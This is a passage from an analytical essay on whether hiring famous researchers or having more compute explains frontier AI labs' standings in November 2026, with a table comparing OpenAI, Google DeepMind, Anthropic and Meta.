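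Earlier start-ups ended in a similar way. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which a co-founder of DeepMind had led. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, whose original team included two researchers who had co-written the Transformer paper, and Google rehired Shazeer from Character.AI. The buyers evidently thought these people were worth a great deal. Yet none of the three companies had stayed at the frontier independently, in large part because of the cost of computing power.

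Anthropic and its less successful counterparts together suggest that a small group of excellent researchers can start a leading lab, but that most such groups don't. Success also seems to take years and a great deal of compute.

### Comparing the cases

The labs' positions in November 2026 do not match how much compute they had or how famous researchers had moved between them. The table's compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, and its scores are from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index.

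| Lab | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Recent moves | Best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Lost leaders in 2024 and researchers in 2025, hired Shazeer in 2026 | 61 to 65 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Lost six prominent researchers in summer 2026 | 61 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Hired Jumper in 2026 | 65 |
| Meta | 996,000 | Hired dozens in 2025, lost Tulloch in 2026 | 44 (Muse Wonder) |

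OpenAI's score is a range because *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, between Fable 5.2 and Neon. The table omits Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which could score several points higher.

The lab that hired the most stars came last of the four, and two labs that lost many of them were near the top. This is weak evidence that stars are useless, because successful labs have the most people whom others want to hire, so they lose more of them, while a lab that is behind has the most reason to pay for outsiders. Similarly, people who have just seen a doctor are on average sicker than those who haven't.

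Compute doesn't explain the order either, since Anthropic was ahead of two labs that had more of it. But the three leading labs were the three with the most compute, and Epoch AI's figures were almost a year old by then. Anthropic's spending had been growing faster than OpenAI's in that time. With four labs, compute and rank would match perfectly by luck one time in 24, so a partial match is very weak evidence.

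Public scores also miss models that a lab has but hasn't released. Mills reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of security problems. Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, and at first offered Argon and Carbon only to selected users. A lab that loses its best researchers can keep scoring well for months if it has a strong model in reserve. The lab that hired them can look slow despite great progress because it is still testing the new model.

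Journalists notice when a chief scientist resigns, but they rarely hear about the engineer who keeps large training runs from failing. If labs depend most on such engineers, studying famous departures won't show how much a lab suffers when it loses its most important people. Labs may also work harder to keep the researchers they most need, in which case those who leave are, on average, easier to replace than those who stay.

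These cases still make some strong claims unlikely. Google and OpenAI both lost several of their most senior researchers and then released models that took first place, so a lab doesn't need all of its most famous people to lead a few months later. Meta hired dozens of excellent researchers and had about a million chips, but did not take the lead within 15 months. But what happened at Google and OpenAI is compatible with a major departure slowing a lab by 10 or 20%, and in a race as close as the one in November 2026, a slowdown of that size could decide which lab is ahead a year later.
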